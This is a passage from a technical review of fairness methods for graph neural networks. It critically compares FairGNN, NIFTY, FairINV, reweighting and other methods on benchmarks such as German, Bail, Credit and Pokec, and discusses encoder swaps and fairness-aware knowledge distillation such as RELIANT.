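FairGNN reduces the gap by 91%, 80%, 49% and 58% in the first four rows. The later studies therefore confirm that FairGNN reduces the gap, but not the size of the reduction.

Part of the variation comes from the selection rule. Qian and colleagues also applied their adaptive rule to the plain GCN, keeping its fairest epoch among those with acceptable accuracy, which leaves FairGNN less unfairness to remove. The results are also noisy. Their figure of 2.4 has a standard deviation of 1.5, and in a separate comparison of selection rules they measured 0.8 for FairGNN under the same rule. The standard deviation in Dong and colleagues' study is 1.8.

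Sasaki also used more training labels than Dai and Wang, who trained on 500 labelled users. Sasaki trained on 60% of the labelled users, about 4,600 in the smaller version and 4,000 in the larger one. Half the labels are positive in the smaller version, compared with 29% in the larger one. Sasaki's 90% accuracy on the larger version is about 20 points above everyone else's on a graph of the same size. Having eight times as many training labels might explain some of this gap. Sasaki may also have merged the users' working fields into two classes differently. Qian and colleagues criticise this merging for oversimplifying the original labels.

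FairGNN had little to correct in the last row, where it appears to fail. In the larger version, 27% of users in one region and 33% in the other have a positive label, so a perfect classifier would have a ΔSP of 6.6 points. The GCN's ΔSP is close to that, at 6.3, and its ΔEO is only 1.3. Sasaki's stopping rule in this experiment also maximised accuracy alone, so it did not favour models with smaller gaps.

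The difference between 6.3 and 6.7 is within the noise. Sasaki's printed variances are consistent with ordinary sampling error only if they were computed on proportions and then multiplied by 100. On that reading, a printed 0.02 means a standard deviation of 1.4 points, which is about the value for both models here.

On Pokec-n, Dai and Wang reported that FairGNN cut ΔSP from 9.6 to 0.8, or by about nine tenths. In the three benchmarks, the gap shrank by only a quarter to a half, from 14.7 to 8.1, from 7.8 to 5.8 and from 7.9 to 4.5.

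Results on the German dataset vary widely between studies, even for a plain GCN with no fairness method. The GCN's ΔSP was 36.7 points in one benchmark, 32.4 in another, and 5.1 in *Fair Graph Neural Network with Supervised Contrastive Regularization* (2024). FairGNN's was 1.8, 14.2 and 8.8, respectively. Because the dataset has only 1,000 clients, ranking methods on it has little value.

### The objection from plain neural networks

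A GNN is worth debiasing only if it predicts better than a model that ignores the edges. Qian and colleagues tested this by comparing the graph methods with an MLP tuned just as carefully. Each table cell gives accuracy, then ΔSP.

| Dataset | MLP | GCN | FairGNN | NIFTY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 71.4 / 7.3 | 71.5 / 36.7 | 69.8 / 1.8 | 70.4 / 4.8 |
| Bail | 88.1 / 0.8 | 84.5 / 7.4 | 84.5 / 7.3 | 77.7 / 5.0 |
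| Credit | 76.9 / 2.3 | 73.6 / 11.5 | 73.4 / 4.4 | 73.5 / 8.6 |
| Pokec-z | 65.2 / 2.8 | 69.4 / 4.8 | 66.0 / 2.4 | 64.5 / 3.5 |
| Pokec-n | 67.4 / 6.6 | 70.2 / 7.8 | 65.7 / 5.8 | 65.6 / 5.7 |
| NBA | 67.3 / 4.0 | 72.0 / 2.0 | 70.3 / 1.9 | 62.4 / 6.2 |

The contrast is most striking on Bail, where the MLP is 3.6 points more accurate than FairGNN and has a ΔSP about a tenth as large. Qian and colleagues blame the edges of the first three graphs, which Agarwal and colleagues derived from the attributes and which can add noise to a GNN.

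On German, FairGNN has a lower ΔSP than the MLP (1.8 against 7.3) and a lower ΔEO (2.0 against 3.3). This contradicts the claim in the paper's written summary that the MLP beats both fair methods on every measure, by a significant margin, on these three graphs.

This result is not a real success for FairGNN either. Its accuracy of 69.8% and F1 of 82.1% are almost the same as those of a classifier that labels every client a good risk (70% and 82.4%), and its AUC is 0.62, compared with 0.72 for the MLP. The MLP's advantage on Credit is equally doubtful, because in four of its five runs it almost certainly predicted approval for everyone.

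The MLP has a low ΔSP on Bail because its errors happen to cancel a difference in the labels. The label is positive for 41% of defendants in one racial group and 34% in the other, so a perfect classifier would have a ΔSP of 7.5 points. The GCN and FairGNN come close to that, at 7.4 and 7.3. On ΔEO the four models are practically tied, between 4.3 and 4.5. Fairness is therefore a reason to choose the MLP if the goal is equal approval rates, but if the goal is equal treatment of people with the same true label, its accuracy is the only reason.

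This base-rate difference probably explains why methods reduce ΔSP so little on Bail. In *Fair Graph Neural Network with Supervised Contrastive Regularization*, all eight models had a ΔSP between 6.5 and 8.0 on that dataset, and FairGNN's 7.4 was slightly above the plain GCN's 6.9.

The edges in Bail may still be useful. The MLPs in Qian and colleagues' search had two to five layers, while FairGNN's encoder was a one-layer GCN. Sasaki got 94.7% accuracy on Bail with a plain H2GCN and 95.7% with FairGNN using H2GCN as its backbone, which also lowered ΔSP from 8.0 to 5.8. The two studies split the data differently, so these figures don't prove that a GNN beats an MLP on Bail, but they show that a one-layer GCN is a poor representative of what GNNs can do.

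On the three social networks, the GCN is 3 to 5 points more accurate than the MLP, so the edges help. FairGNN loses most of that advantage on Pokec-z and all of it on Pokec-n, and ends close to the MLP in both accuracy and ΔSP. The MLP trains faster and has no adversary whose training can fail. On data like this, it is the sensible default until a fair GNN clearly beats it.

### Graphs on which the edges matter

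Qian and colleagues addressed their own objection by building seven datasets in which the edges improve prediction but also increase bias. Two are fully synthetic, with 5,000 nodes each. Half of a node's 48 attributes depend on its label and half on its group. Each pair of nodes is joined with a small probability that depends on both nodes' labels and groups. In Syn-1, for example, the probability is 0.008 for two nodes with label 0 in group 0, and 0.004 for two nodes with label 0 in group 1.

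Because of the uneven density, a GCN improves accuracy more for one group than the other. On Syn-1, replacing the MLP with a GCN raised accuracy for group 0 nodes with label 0 from 82% to 95%. For group 1 nodes with the same label, accuracy rose only from 77% to 79%, so the GCN wrongly predicts the positive label more often for group 1.

Each model's cell in the table again gives accuracy and ΔSP. The second column gives the ΔSP of a perfect classifier, calculated from the group counts that Qian and colleagues list.

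| Dataset | Difference in base rates | MLP | GCN | FairGNN | NIFTY |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syn-1 | 0.7 | 78.8 / 1.8 | 87.0 / 11.0 | 85.1 / 1.8 | 80.2 / 15.8 |
| Syn-2 | 11.7 | 71.0 / 10.5 | 79.0 / 22.0 | 74.7 / 1.2 | 73.1 / 31.9 |
| New German | 7.5 | 71.4 / 7.3 | 82.1 / 24.5 | 77.5 / 18.9 | 74.4 / 4.3 |
| New Bail | 7.5 | 88.1 / 0.8 | 92.2 / 10.0 | 91.6 / 9.3 | 80.5 / 5.4 |
| New Credit | 5.6 | 76.9 / 2.3 | 82.6 / 16.9 | 79.0 / 6.8 | 75.7 / 6.9 |
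| Sport | 85.5 | 66.9 / 30.4 | 95.2 / 81.1 | 94.5 / 78.5 | 89.0 / 70.2 |
| Occupation | 33.5 | 78.6 / 21.4 | 81.7 / 25.2 | 80.9 / 22.8 | 78.1 / 20.9 |

The best evidence for FairGNN outside its original paper comes from Syn-2. There, FairGNN is 3.7 points more accurate than the MLP and 4.2 points less accurate than the GCN. Its ΔSP is 1.2 points, compared with 10.5 for the MLP and 22.0 for the GCN. NIFTY, which does not account for proxies for s, has a ΔSP of 31.9 points.

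The "new" versions of German, Bail and Credit are weaker evidence. Qian and colleagues kept the people and their attributes but edited the edges according to the labels. In German, they deleted 4,000 edges between people with different labels and added 2,500 between people with the same label. The new edges therefore carry information about the label, so a GCN's accuracy must rise. These graphs test how a fair method behaves when edges are informative, but they can't show whether edges between real bank clients are informative. Anyone rebuilding New Credit should check the edge count, because the paper mentions removing 30,000 edges while the published totals differ by 300,000.

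The Sport and Occupation datasets come from real Twitter accounts. In Sport, the nodes are professional basketball and baseball players, an edge means one follows the other, and the model predicts the sport. Race is the sensitive attribute. The GCN has 95% accuracy and a ΔSP of 81 points, while the MLP has 67% accuracy.

That gap is weak evidence of unfairness. About 92% of the white players in the data play baseball and 93% of the black players play basketball, so a perfect classifier would have a ΔSP of 85.5. Zhao and Gordon's bound limits a model with a ΔSP of zero to at most 57% accuracy. FairGNN's ΔEO of 2.2 points is more informative here because the label, a player's sport, is a plain fact.

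The task in the Occupation dataset is to predict whether a user works in computer science or psychology, with gender as the sensitive attribute. About 49% of the men and 16% of the women are in computer science. FairGNN lowered ΔSP from 25.2 to 22.8 and ΔEO from 16.0 to 14.9, but both were still higher than the MLP's 21.4 and 13.1. On the only two new datasets with real edges, most of the gap between groups remained with FairGNN.

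### Whether fairness costs accuracy

To measure the trade-off, Sasaki calculated the correlation between predictive performance and the fairness gap on each graph, across up to 96 combinations of method, backbone and stopping rule. A positive correlation means that combinations with better predictions tended to have larger gaps.

| Graph | Accuracy and ΔSP | AUC and ΔSP | Accuracy and ΔEO |
|---|---|---|---|
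| Credit | 0.23 | 0.62 | 0.13 |
| Bail | 0.11 | 0.05 | −0.52 |
| Pokec-n, smaller | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| Pokec-z, smaller | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| Pokec-n, larger | −0.33 | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Pokec-z, larger | 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.22 |
| DBpedia | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| YAGO | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| Wikidata | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.65 |

On Bail and the larger Pokec graphs, there is no consistent trade-off between accuracy and fairness, and in some columns the more accurate configurations were also fairer. On the three knowledge graphs, the trade-off is strong on every measure in the table.

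The causes differ between the knowledge graphs. In Wikidata the task is to identify politicians, who make up 77% of the labelled men but 21% of the labelled women. A perfect classifier would have a ΔSP of 56 points, so no model can achieve both perfect accuracy and parity. Some models with a low ΔSP had also learned very little. With a GCN and the accuracy rule, the plain model had a ΔSP of 2.0 and an accuracy of 67.1%, while labelling everyone a politician would score 66.8%. FairSIN learned more, reaching 73.0%, but its ΔSP was 21.1.

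YAGO is more interesting because its labels don't force a trade-off between fairness and accuracy. The task separates people in politics, government or academia from people in the arts, and the two nationality groups have almost the same share of each. A perfect classifier would therefore have a ΔSP of about 2 points. The plain GCN was right 70% of the time and had a ΔSP of 24.4. The trade-off holds among mediocre models, which probably gain accuracy from connections and attributes that also correlate with nationality. A much better model could in principle be both fairer and more accurate. DBpedia adds little, since no method exceeded 60% accuracy in the two settings that Sasaki tabulates.

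These correlations compare different methods, so they don't measure how much accuracy one method loses as its fairness penalty rises. Dong and colleagues plotted AUC against ΔEO for FairGNN on the Credit dataset, using the settings from their hyperparameter search. The plot shows a frontier, and for settings on it the search found no alternative that improved both measures. A model well inside its frontier can become both fairer and more accurate, which probably explains many of the reported fairness gains with no loss of accuracy. A well-tuned model already on the frontier can improve on one measure only by getting worse on the other.

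A method that targets a different kind of fairness can also widen the group gap. Individual fairness means that similar people receive similar predictions, without reference to any group. Dong and colleagues tested three methods for it. On Pokec-z, REDRESS and GUIDE raised ΔSP from 10.2 points to about 16, while InFoRM lowered it to 4.7.

### Simple methods against elaborate ones

In Sasaki's comparison, several methods designed for fairness often made predictions less fair. With a GCN and models selected by accuracy, NIFTY had a larger statistical parity gap (ΔSP) than the plain GCN on eight of the nine graphs, FairSIN on six and FairGNN on four. This is partly because the selection rule ignores fairness.

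Two much simpler methods ranked near FairGNN on fairness. Undersampling discards part of the training data to balance it, and FairDrop removes edges that contribute to bias. On the smaller Pokec-z, undersampling had the lowest ΔSP, 1.75 points compared with FairGNN's 3.0.

One of the five undersampling runs there almost certainly made no positive predictions. The average F1 of 51.8% and the reported variance fit four runs at about 65% and one at zero. That run would have a ΔSP of zero, and without it the average ΔSP would be about 2.2. The F1 average is in the row labelled AUC in Sasaki's results tables, because the AUC and F1 labels appear to be swapped. On Credit, for instance, every method's "AUC" is close to 87.6%, which is the F1 of a classifier that approves everyone.

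*Geometrical fairness in graph neural networks* widens the field to models that use no graph at all. It proposes fair versions of a sheaf model, a GNN that learns a small matrix for each connection instead of a single weight, and averages every model's results over several datasets. A selection from its table:

| Model | Uses the edges | Accuracy | ΔSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | Yes | 66.4 | 8.6 |
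| FairGNN | Yes | 68.0 | 5.2 |
| Undersampling | Yes | 66.8 | 3.7 |
| Best-balanced fair sheaf model | Yes | 70.2 | 6.0 |
| MLP | No | 67.4 | 8.5 |
| XGBoost | No | 70.0 | 9.2 |
| Reweighting | No | 70.3 | 5.2 |
| MLP with an adversary | No | 67.3 | 12.6 |

Reweighting, a 2009 method, weights the training examples so that group and label are unrelated in the weighted data. It matches FairGNN's ΔSP and is 2.3 points more accurate, without using the graph's edges. The standard deviations are around 5 points for both gaps, so the table doesn't establish a ranking, but it also gives no reason to prefer FairGNN.

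The paper's summary overstates how well its own models rank. It ranks models by their distance from an ideal point with perfect accuracy and no fairness gap, and puts the table's sheaf model first, at 30.7. Reweighting and another non-graph method are slightly closer, at 30.5 and 30.6. The distance is also a poor measure of fairness. For a model that is wrong 30% of the time, eliminating a 5-point gap reduces the distance only from 30.4 to 30.0.

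*Disparity, Inequality, and Accuracy Tradeoffs in Graph Neural Networks for Node Classification* (Merchant and Castillo, 2023) also concludes that no single intervention gives the best trade-off in all cases. Its published code, *arpitdm/gnn_accuracy_fairness_tradeoff* (2023), covers German, Credit, Pokec-z and Penn94, with GCN, GraphSAGE and GIN as backbones. The baselines in the code include NIFTY and EDITS but not FairGNN.

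*FairEdit* (2022) re-ran FairGNN and NIFTY alongside its own method, which adds and deletes edges. On the German and Credit datasets, the ranking of the three methods depended on the underlying GNN. FairGNN was incompatible with APPNP's architecture.

### Running time and memory

Many of the fair methods can't handle large graphs. In Dong and colleagues' benchmark, EDITS and FairEdit ran out of memory on both Pokec graphs and both co-authorship networks, and FairVGNN ran out on the co-authorship networks. FairGNN failed only on the largest network, which has 129,726 researchers. NIFTY was the only GNN-based method for group fairness to finish on all seven graphs. EDITS was also among the slowest, because it optimises the structure of the whole graph. REDRESS was slow because it ranks the similarities between all nodes in every epoch.

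FairGNN probably failed because of its code, not its method. A full table with an entry for every pair of 129,726 nodes takes about 67 gigabytes, more than the 48 gigabytes on Dong and colleagues' listed graphics card, but a GNN needs to store only the edges that exist. Sasaki trained FairGNN on Wikidata, with 1.1 million people and 4.9 million edges, on a card that also had 48 gigabytes. FairGNN and the plain GCN each used about 34 gigabytes, though Sasaki often had to shrink the models' hidden layers to fit that graph. On the larger Pokec-z, each needed about 5 gigabytes.

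The backbone can affect memory use and running time more than the fairness method does. H2GCN tripled the plain model's memory use on the larger Pokec-z and was much slower than the other backbones with every method. FairGB, a fairness method that rebalances the training data, used 20 gigabytes of memory on Credit, compared with 1.5 for the plain GCN, and ran out of memory on the five largest graphs. BIND, which looks for training nodes that make predictions less fair and removes them, finished within 24 hours only on the two smaller Pokec graphs.

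### Evidence from real use

None of these studies documents an organisation using a fair GNN to make decisions about people. Dong and colleagues wrote in 2024 that they had not yet seen extensive deployment, which they blamed on the lack of a comprehensive comparison between methods. They describe financial firms that use GNNs on transaction networks, for example to assess loan applications, but those are ordinary GNNs.

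No benchmark here combines real connections with a decision that affects the people in the graph. Only Bail, Credit and German involve such decisions, and their links are artificial. These studies therefore can't show how a fair GNN performs in the setting that motivates the research.

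## Changing the graph encoder inside a fair training method

Researchers often say that their fair GNN methods work with any backbone. Dai and Wang say this about FairGNN, whose encoder can be any GNN built from aggregate and combine steps. The claim matters to someone who wants to add fairness terms to an existing GraphSAGE model, for example. The equations usually allow the swap, but the fairness gap doesn't always shrink as it did with the original encoder.

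### What the encoder has to provide

FairGNN's penalties use nothing from inside the encoder. The adversary reads the final vectors, stacked into a matrix H with one row per node, and the covariance constraint reads the scores ŷ. Any encoder that meets four conditions will therefore run:

- It produces a vector of the same length for every node, including unlabelled ones, because both penalties cover the whole graph.
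- The rows of H stay in the same order and number as the estimates ŝ.
- Gradients can pass from H back to the encoder's weights.
- The classifier uses H and nothing else.

Dai and Wang's proof of statistical parity relies on ŷ depending only on h. If a new model also feeds the raw attributes into its final layer, the groups can have identical representations and still get different rates of positive predictions. APPNP poses a different problem. Its usual version computes class scores before averaging them over neighbours, so there is no hidden vector after the last round of averaging for an adversary to take as input. That may be why *FairEdit* found FairGNN incompatible with APPNP.

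Other methods ask for more:

| Method | What it needs from the encoder |
|---|---|
| FairGNN | A final vector and a score for every node |
| NIFTY | Two passes per training step, and a weight matrix in each layer to normalise |
| FairVGNN | A first layer with separate weights for each attribute |
| FairGB | A node set that can change during training |
| FairSIN, FairDrop, undersampling | Nothing special, since they change the data |
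| FMP, FairProp | They are encoders themselves, so there is nothing to swap |

Sasaki found that FairGB does not work with H2GCN. FairGB balances the groups by blending existing nodes into new ones, which changes the number of nodes during training, but H2GCN requires that number to stay constant. H2GCN treats direct neighbours and nodes two steps away separately, and implementations usually compute both sets once, before training starts. Combining the two methods would require recomputing those sets whenever FairGB changes the nodes.

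A combination of training method and encoder can also meet the formal requirements but need more memory than the hardware has. On Wikidata, NIFTY used 32 gigabytes of memory with a GCN but exceeded the 48-gigabyte limit with H2GCN. On DBpedia, replacing the GCN with H2GCN raised NIFTY's memory use from 8 to 30 gigabytes.

FairVGNN's theoretical guarantee depends on the encoder. *Improving Fairness in Graph Neural Networks via Mitigating Sensitive Attribute Leakage* (2022) proves that the method's cap on first-layer weights limits the difference between the groups' average representations. The proof assumes one layer that averages over neighbours, but GIN adds the neighbours' vectors. Suppose an attribute averages 1 in both groups, but people in group A have 20 friends and people in group B have 10. Averaging gives about 1 for everyone, while adding gives about 20 for A and 10 for B. With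 GIN, the number of friends therefore becomes a proxy for the group, a case the proof doesn't cover.

### FairGNN on four encoders

Dai and Wang's good results with a GCN and a GAT, described earlier, come from a mild test because the two encoders are similar. Both average over neighbours and have two layers, and their untreated fairness gaps on Pokec-z were almost the same. Dai and Wang also used different penalty weights for the two encoders, so their results show that FairGNN can be tuned for either one, but not that a single setting works for both.

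Zhu and colleagues ran a harder test in their paper on FairINV, a method that trains a model to perform evenly across inferred groups. They ran NIFTY, FairGNN, FairVGNN and FairINV with each of three encoders, a one-layer GCN, a one-layer GIN and a two-layer GraphSAGE. The table gives ΔSP in percentage points.

| Dataset | Encoder | Untreated | NIFTY | FairGNN | FairVGNN | FairINV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
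| German | GCN | 36.3 | 2.6 | 3.5 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| | GIN | 14.9 | 5.3 | 15.6 | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| | GraphSAGE | 26.9 | 5.9 | 27.5 | 3.0 | 0.3 |
| Bail | GCN | 9.2 | 3.5 | 6.7 | 6.3 | 3.6 |
| | GIN | 8.4 | 5.4 | 8.9 | 7.0 | 7.4 |
| | GraphSAGE | 2.5 | 6.2 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| Pokec-z | GCN | 3.9 | 3.1 | 2.9 | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| | GIN | 3.2 | 3.6 | 4.0 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| | GraphSAGE | 5.0 | 3.7 | 5.5 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
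| Pokec-n | GCN | 2.8 | 6.0 | 2.3 | 4.4 | 1.2 |
| | GIN | 2.6 | 3.3 | 2.3 | 6.1 | 1.4 |
| | GraphSAGE | 1.0 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 4.9 | 1.0 |

FairGNN lowered the gap on all four datasets with a GCN, but in only two of the eight encoder-dataset pairs with GIN and GraphSAGE. Most of these differences are smaller than the variation between runs, but FairGNN clearly failed on German with GraphSAGE, where it didn't reduce a 27-point gap. With a GCN, it cut the gap on German from 36 points to 3.5. FairVGNN's success depended more on the dataset. It lowered the gap on German and Pokec-z with every encoder and raised it on Pokec-n with every encoder.

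FairINV lowered the gap in all twelve cases, though by only 0.03 points in one. Zhu and colleagues had designed and tuned FairINV themselves, but for the other methods they followed the settings each method's designers recommend, and Dai and Wang's paper gives settings only for GCN and GAT. *Improving Fairness in Graph Neural Networks via Counterfactual Debiasing* likewise reports that its own method, Fair-ICD, beat the best baseline on both gaps across three encoders. Such results are weak evidence that one method depends less on its encoder than another.

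FairINV's tiny fairness gaps on German need the same caution with GIN and GraphSAGE as with the GCN, because with all three encoders its F1 is within 0.2 points of the F1 of a classifier that labels every client a good risk.

Tuning probably explains much of FairGNN's failure on German. *Improving Fairness in Graph Neural Networks via Mitigating Sensitive Attribute Leakage* ran FairGNN on the same three encoders and tuned every model individually. FairGNN's ΔSP on German was 3.5 with a GCN, 6.9 with GIN and 7.7 with GraphSAGE, all far below the untreated gaps. However, the two papers don't provide independent evidence about the GCN, because their AUC, F1 and both gaps for FairGNN on German are identical down to the standard deviations.

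Even with tuning, no encoder worked best with FairGNN on every dataset. On Credit, FairGNN barely changed the GCN's gap (12.9 to 12.6 points) but cut GIN's from 14.5 to 4.7 and GraphSAGE's from 15.7 to 6.2. On German, it reduced the GCN's gap the most.

### Other methods that depend on the encoder

Agarwal and colleagues tested NIFTY on five encoders. On Credit, its ΔSP was 4.9 points with GIN and 12.7 with GraphSAGE, but with both encoders, flipping s changed the prediction for fewer than 1% of people. NIFTY trains for this stability when s is flipped, but not for statistical parity.

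A method can also depend on how an encoder makes its mistakes. Grad2Fair, by Zhu and colleagues, gives extra weight to nodes that a deliberately biased model misclassifies. They report that its F1 on Bail fell sharply when they replaced the GCN with GIN. FDKD, which also reweights training examples without using s, did worse with GIN on Bail too. They suggest that GIN is good at picking up local structure, but there is little of it in Bail's similarity-based edges, so nodes that the model is sure about look like nodes that it isn't. However, GIN may simply be hard to train on this graph. In the FairINV experiments, plain GIN had an average F1 of 64% on Bail with a standard deviation of 8.7, while the GCN had an average of 79% with a standard deviation of 0.7.

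### Sasaki's measure of sensitivity

Sasaki tried to put a number on how much each method depends on its backbone. The paper describes the measure only in words, as the standard deviation of the ratios of performance change when the backbone changes. The likeliest reading is to keep the method, graph and stopping rule fixed, and write each change from backbone a to backbone b as a percentage of the starting value:

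$$r_{a\to b} = 100\cdot\frac{m_b-m_a}{m_a},$$

where m is the metric, such as ΔSP. The sensitivity is then the standard deviation of these percentages. The paper doesn't say which backbone serves as the starting point, or how it pools results from different graphs. The similarity graphs below are Bail and Credit, which Sasaki calls synthetic.

| Method | ΔSP, similarity | ΔSP, social | ΔSP, knowledge | Accuracy, similarity | Accuracy, social | Accuracy, knowledge |
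|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated GNN | 286 | 27 | 2,281 | 3.4 | 8.2 | 6.3 |
| FairGNN | 793 | 26 | 2,685 | 3.7 | 6.7 | 5.4 |
| NIFTY | 246 | 22 | 171 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 4.8 |
| FairSIN | 29 | 31 | 186 | 1.9 | 2.5 | 3.9 |
| Undersampling | 62 | 54 | 1,311 | 4.9 | 6.6 | 7.1 |
| FairDrop | 28 | 66 | 84 | 2.3 | 10.2 | 5.6 |

On knowledge graphs, FairGNN's instability score is 2,685 and FairSIN's is 186, but the untreated GNN scores 2,281, so most of FairGNN's instability would be there without it. On social graphs, FairGNN and the untreated GNN score about the same. FairGNN looks much more unstable than the untreated GNN only on Bail and Credit.

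The very large values come largely from dividing by gaps close to zero. In Sasaki's results for Credit, FairGNN has a ΔSP of 3.96 points in one setting (GCN, with the accuracy stopping rule) and 0.06 in another (H2GCN, with the Mixed rule). The 3.9-point difference is a change of −98% from the first setting to the second, but +6,500% from the second to the first. The 0.06 comes from a model with an accuracy of 78.4%, close to the 78% of a classifier that approves everyone, so a model that approves almost everyone can greatly inflate the score.

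A low score doesn't show that a method is fair either, because a gap that stays large changes little in percentage terms. FairSIN's ΔSP on YAGO, for example, was 22.1 points in the first of those settings and 17.8 in the second. The accuracy columns are easier to trust because accuracy never comes near zero, and FairSIN's accuracy is steadier than FairGNN's on all three kinds of graph. For the gaps, the spread in percentage points would be more informative than the spread in ratios.

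### How to make the swap

Replacing the encoder in FairGNN takes six steps:

1. Train the new encoder without any fairness terms, on the same data splits and seeds and with the same stopping rule. Its gaps, and not the old encoder's, are the baseline for everything that follows.
2. Create a new adversary and a new final layer. Both have one weight for each entry of h, and the length of h usually changes. Dai and Wang used 128 entries for the GCN, and 64 or 32 for the GAT.
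3. Pretrain the estimator again from scratch. It is a separate GCN, so it could seem safe to reuse, but FairGNN's joint training also updates the estimator, and the old one has adapted to the old encoder's predictions.
4. Search both penalty weights again over their full ranges, and reset the accuracy thresholds if the stopping rule has any. Dai and Wang's grid has five values for the adversary and seven for the covariance constraint, which makes 35 combinations, or 175 runs with five seeds.
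5. Train fresh probes on the new representations. A new encoder can leave different traces of s, and one that adds up its neighbours can reveal how many there are.
6. Report the old and new encoders together, each with and without FairGNN, beside the classifier that gives everyone the most common label.

Step 1 keeps the stopping rule fixed because it can matter more than the encoder. Sasaki scored how sensitive FairGNN's ΔSP is to changes in the stopping rule and in the backbone. The stopping-rule scores were 1,172, 67 and 5,924 on the three kinds of graph, each higher than the backbone score for the same kind of graph.

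Step 4 is likely to matter most for the adversary, which works on h. The scale of h can change a great deal with the encoder. For a user with 18 neighbours, a sum is 18 times as large as an average. The covariance constraint works on ŷ, which lies between 0 and 1 with any encoder.

### The swap on German

Suppose a bank uses FairGNN with a GCN and is considering GIN or GraphSAGE instead. Most of the numbers in this example come from the individually tuned runs on German.

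| Encoder | Training | Accuracy | AUC | F1 | ΔSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | Plain | 73.4 | 74.1 | 82.5 | 35.2 |
| GCN | FairGNN | 69.7 | 67.4 | 82.0 | 3.5 |
| GIN | Plain | 73.8 | 72.7 | 82.8 | 13.6 |
| GIN | FairGNN | 72.2 | 73.0 | 83.2 | 6.9 |
| GraphSAGE | Plain | 72.2 | 75.7 | 81.3 | 24.3 |
| GraphSAGE | FairGNN | 70.6 | 65.9 | 82.3 | 7.7 |
| None | Everyone a good risk | 70.0 | 50.0 | 82.4 | 0 |

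Switching from the plain GCN to the plain GIN lowers ΔSP by 21.6 points without any fairness method. Adding FairGNN to GIN lowers it by another 6.7 points. Someone who compared FairGNN on GIN with the plain GCN would credit FairGNN with the whole 28.3-point reduction.

Even that reduction depends on step 4, since FairGNN on GIN did not shrink the gap at all with the recommended settings.

The last row of the table, a classifier that labels everyone a good risk, changes the ranking. FairGNN on the GCN has the smallest gap, but its accuracy and F1 are slightly below that classifier's. On GraphSAGE, FairGNN lowers AUC by almost 10 points and ends close to the same classifier. On GIN, it keeps its AUC and is clearly more accurate than that classifier, so GIN is the best of the three choices, even though its gap is about twice the GCN's.

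The bank would still have to do step 5 itself, because neither paper's results include a fresh probe of FairGNN's representations. It would also need more than five seeds. The ΔSP of 6.9 has a standard deviation of 4.4, so these runs can't show whether GIN's gap is really larger than the GCN's.

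## Using a fair model as the teacher of another model

An organisation that already has a fair model could train a new model to copy it instead of repeating FairGNN's training on a new encoder. This is knowledge distillation. A trained model, the teacher, scores every node, and a second model, the student, learns to produce the same scores. The student is usually smaller or faster. A common loss for the student is

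$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_C+\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathrm{softmax}(z^T/\tau)\,\big\|\,\mathrm{softmax}(z^S/\tau)\big),$$

where z^T and z^S are the teacher's and student's class scores, L_C is the cross-entropy on the known labels, and α sets the weight on copying. The temperature τ softens the probabilities. If the teacher's scores for two classes differ by 2, it gives the likelier class a probability of 88% when τ is 1 and 62% when τ is 4. At higher temperatures, the student therefore learns more about how the teacher rates the less likely class.

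### What a student inherits

The copying term trains the student to reproduce the teacher's predictions, including their group gaps. A student that matches the teacher's prediction on every node has the same ΔSP and ΔEO as the teacher. Deleting s from the student's inputs doesn't prevent this, for the same reason that it doesn't make an ordinary GNN fair.

Real students match their teachers imperfectly. Let e_g be the share of group g for which the two models predict different labels. Each disagreement changes the group's number of positive predictions by one, so

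$$\big|\Delta_{SP}^{S}-\Delta_{SP}^{T}\big|\le e_0+e_1.$$

If a student disagrees with its teacher on 5% of each group, the gap between the groups' positive prediction rates can change by up to 10 points. That is about the difference between a plain GCN and FairGNN in Dai and Wang's results on Pokec-z, so a student could copy 95% of a fair teacher's predictions and still lose the fairness improvement. Papers on distillation often report overall agreement, or fidelity, which doesn't show whether the disagreements favour one group.

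Copying scores also leaves the student's hidden layers unconstrained. FairGNN's adversary removes information about s from the teacher's representations, but the loss above doesn't remove it from the student's, so the student needs its own probe.

### RELIANT: correcting for a biased teacher

A large teacher may be impractical to retrain for fairness. *RELIANT* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) therefore leaves the biased teacher unchanged and corrects the student. It gives each node a few extra learned attributes, called a proxy of bias. The proxy is meant to absorb the student's dependence on s during training, so that removing it afterwards also removes the bias.

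Write P for the matrix of proxies and P̄ for the same matrix with every row replaced by the average row. B is a smooth approximation of the gap between groups. RELIANT needs an approximation because ΔSP counts predictions on each side of a threshold, so it gives no useful gradient. Training alternates between two updates:

$$\min_{\phi}\ \sum_v d\big(z_v^T,z_v^S\big)+\lambda\,B(\phi,\bar P),\qquad \max_{P}\ B(\phi,P).$$

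RELIANT trains the student's weights φ to match the teacher's scores, as measured by the distance d, while keeping the gap small when everyone has the same proxy. It trains the proxies to make the gap as large as possible when each person has their own proxy. At prediction time, everyone gets the average proxy, which carries no information about s, so RELIANT needs s only during training, to compute B.

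The experiments use two existing distillation methods, CPF and GraphAKD, with GCN and GraphSAGE teachers. DBLP and DBLP-L are co-authorship networks in which the model predicts a researcher's field and the sensitive attribute is the continent of their institution. Each cell gives ΔSP for the teacher, the ordinary student and the RELIANT student, in that order.

| Method and teacher | DBLP | DBLP-L | Credit | Recidivism |
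|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPF, GCN | 7.7 / 8.6 / 2.3 | 7.3 / 7.2 / 3.1 | 15.8 / 14.9 / 10.3 | 6.1 / 6.9 / 4.1 |
| CPF, GraphSAGE | 8.3 / 8.3 / 2.0 | 7.8 / 7.0 / 3.0 | 14.1 / 13.4 / 10.1 | 6.5 / 4.4 / 3.9 |
| GraphAKD, GCN | 7.7 / 7.9 / 3.7 | 7.3 / 6.8 / 5.2 | 15.8 / 13.6 / 8.5 | 6.1 / 6.5 / 5.7 |
| GraphAKD, GraphSAGE | 8.3 / 7.5 / 4.9 | 7.8 / 7.3 / 4.1 | 14.1 / 14.4 / 5.0 | 6.5 / 6.2 / 6.1 |

Ordinary students clearly inherit the teacher's bias, but their ΔSP is higher than the teacher's in only 5 of the 16 settings, and never by more than 0.9 points. Dong and colleagues write that students inherit and even exaggerate the bias in all cases, but these ΔSP results don't support the claim of exaggeration.

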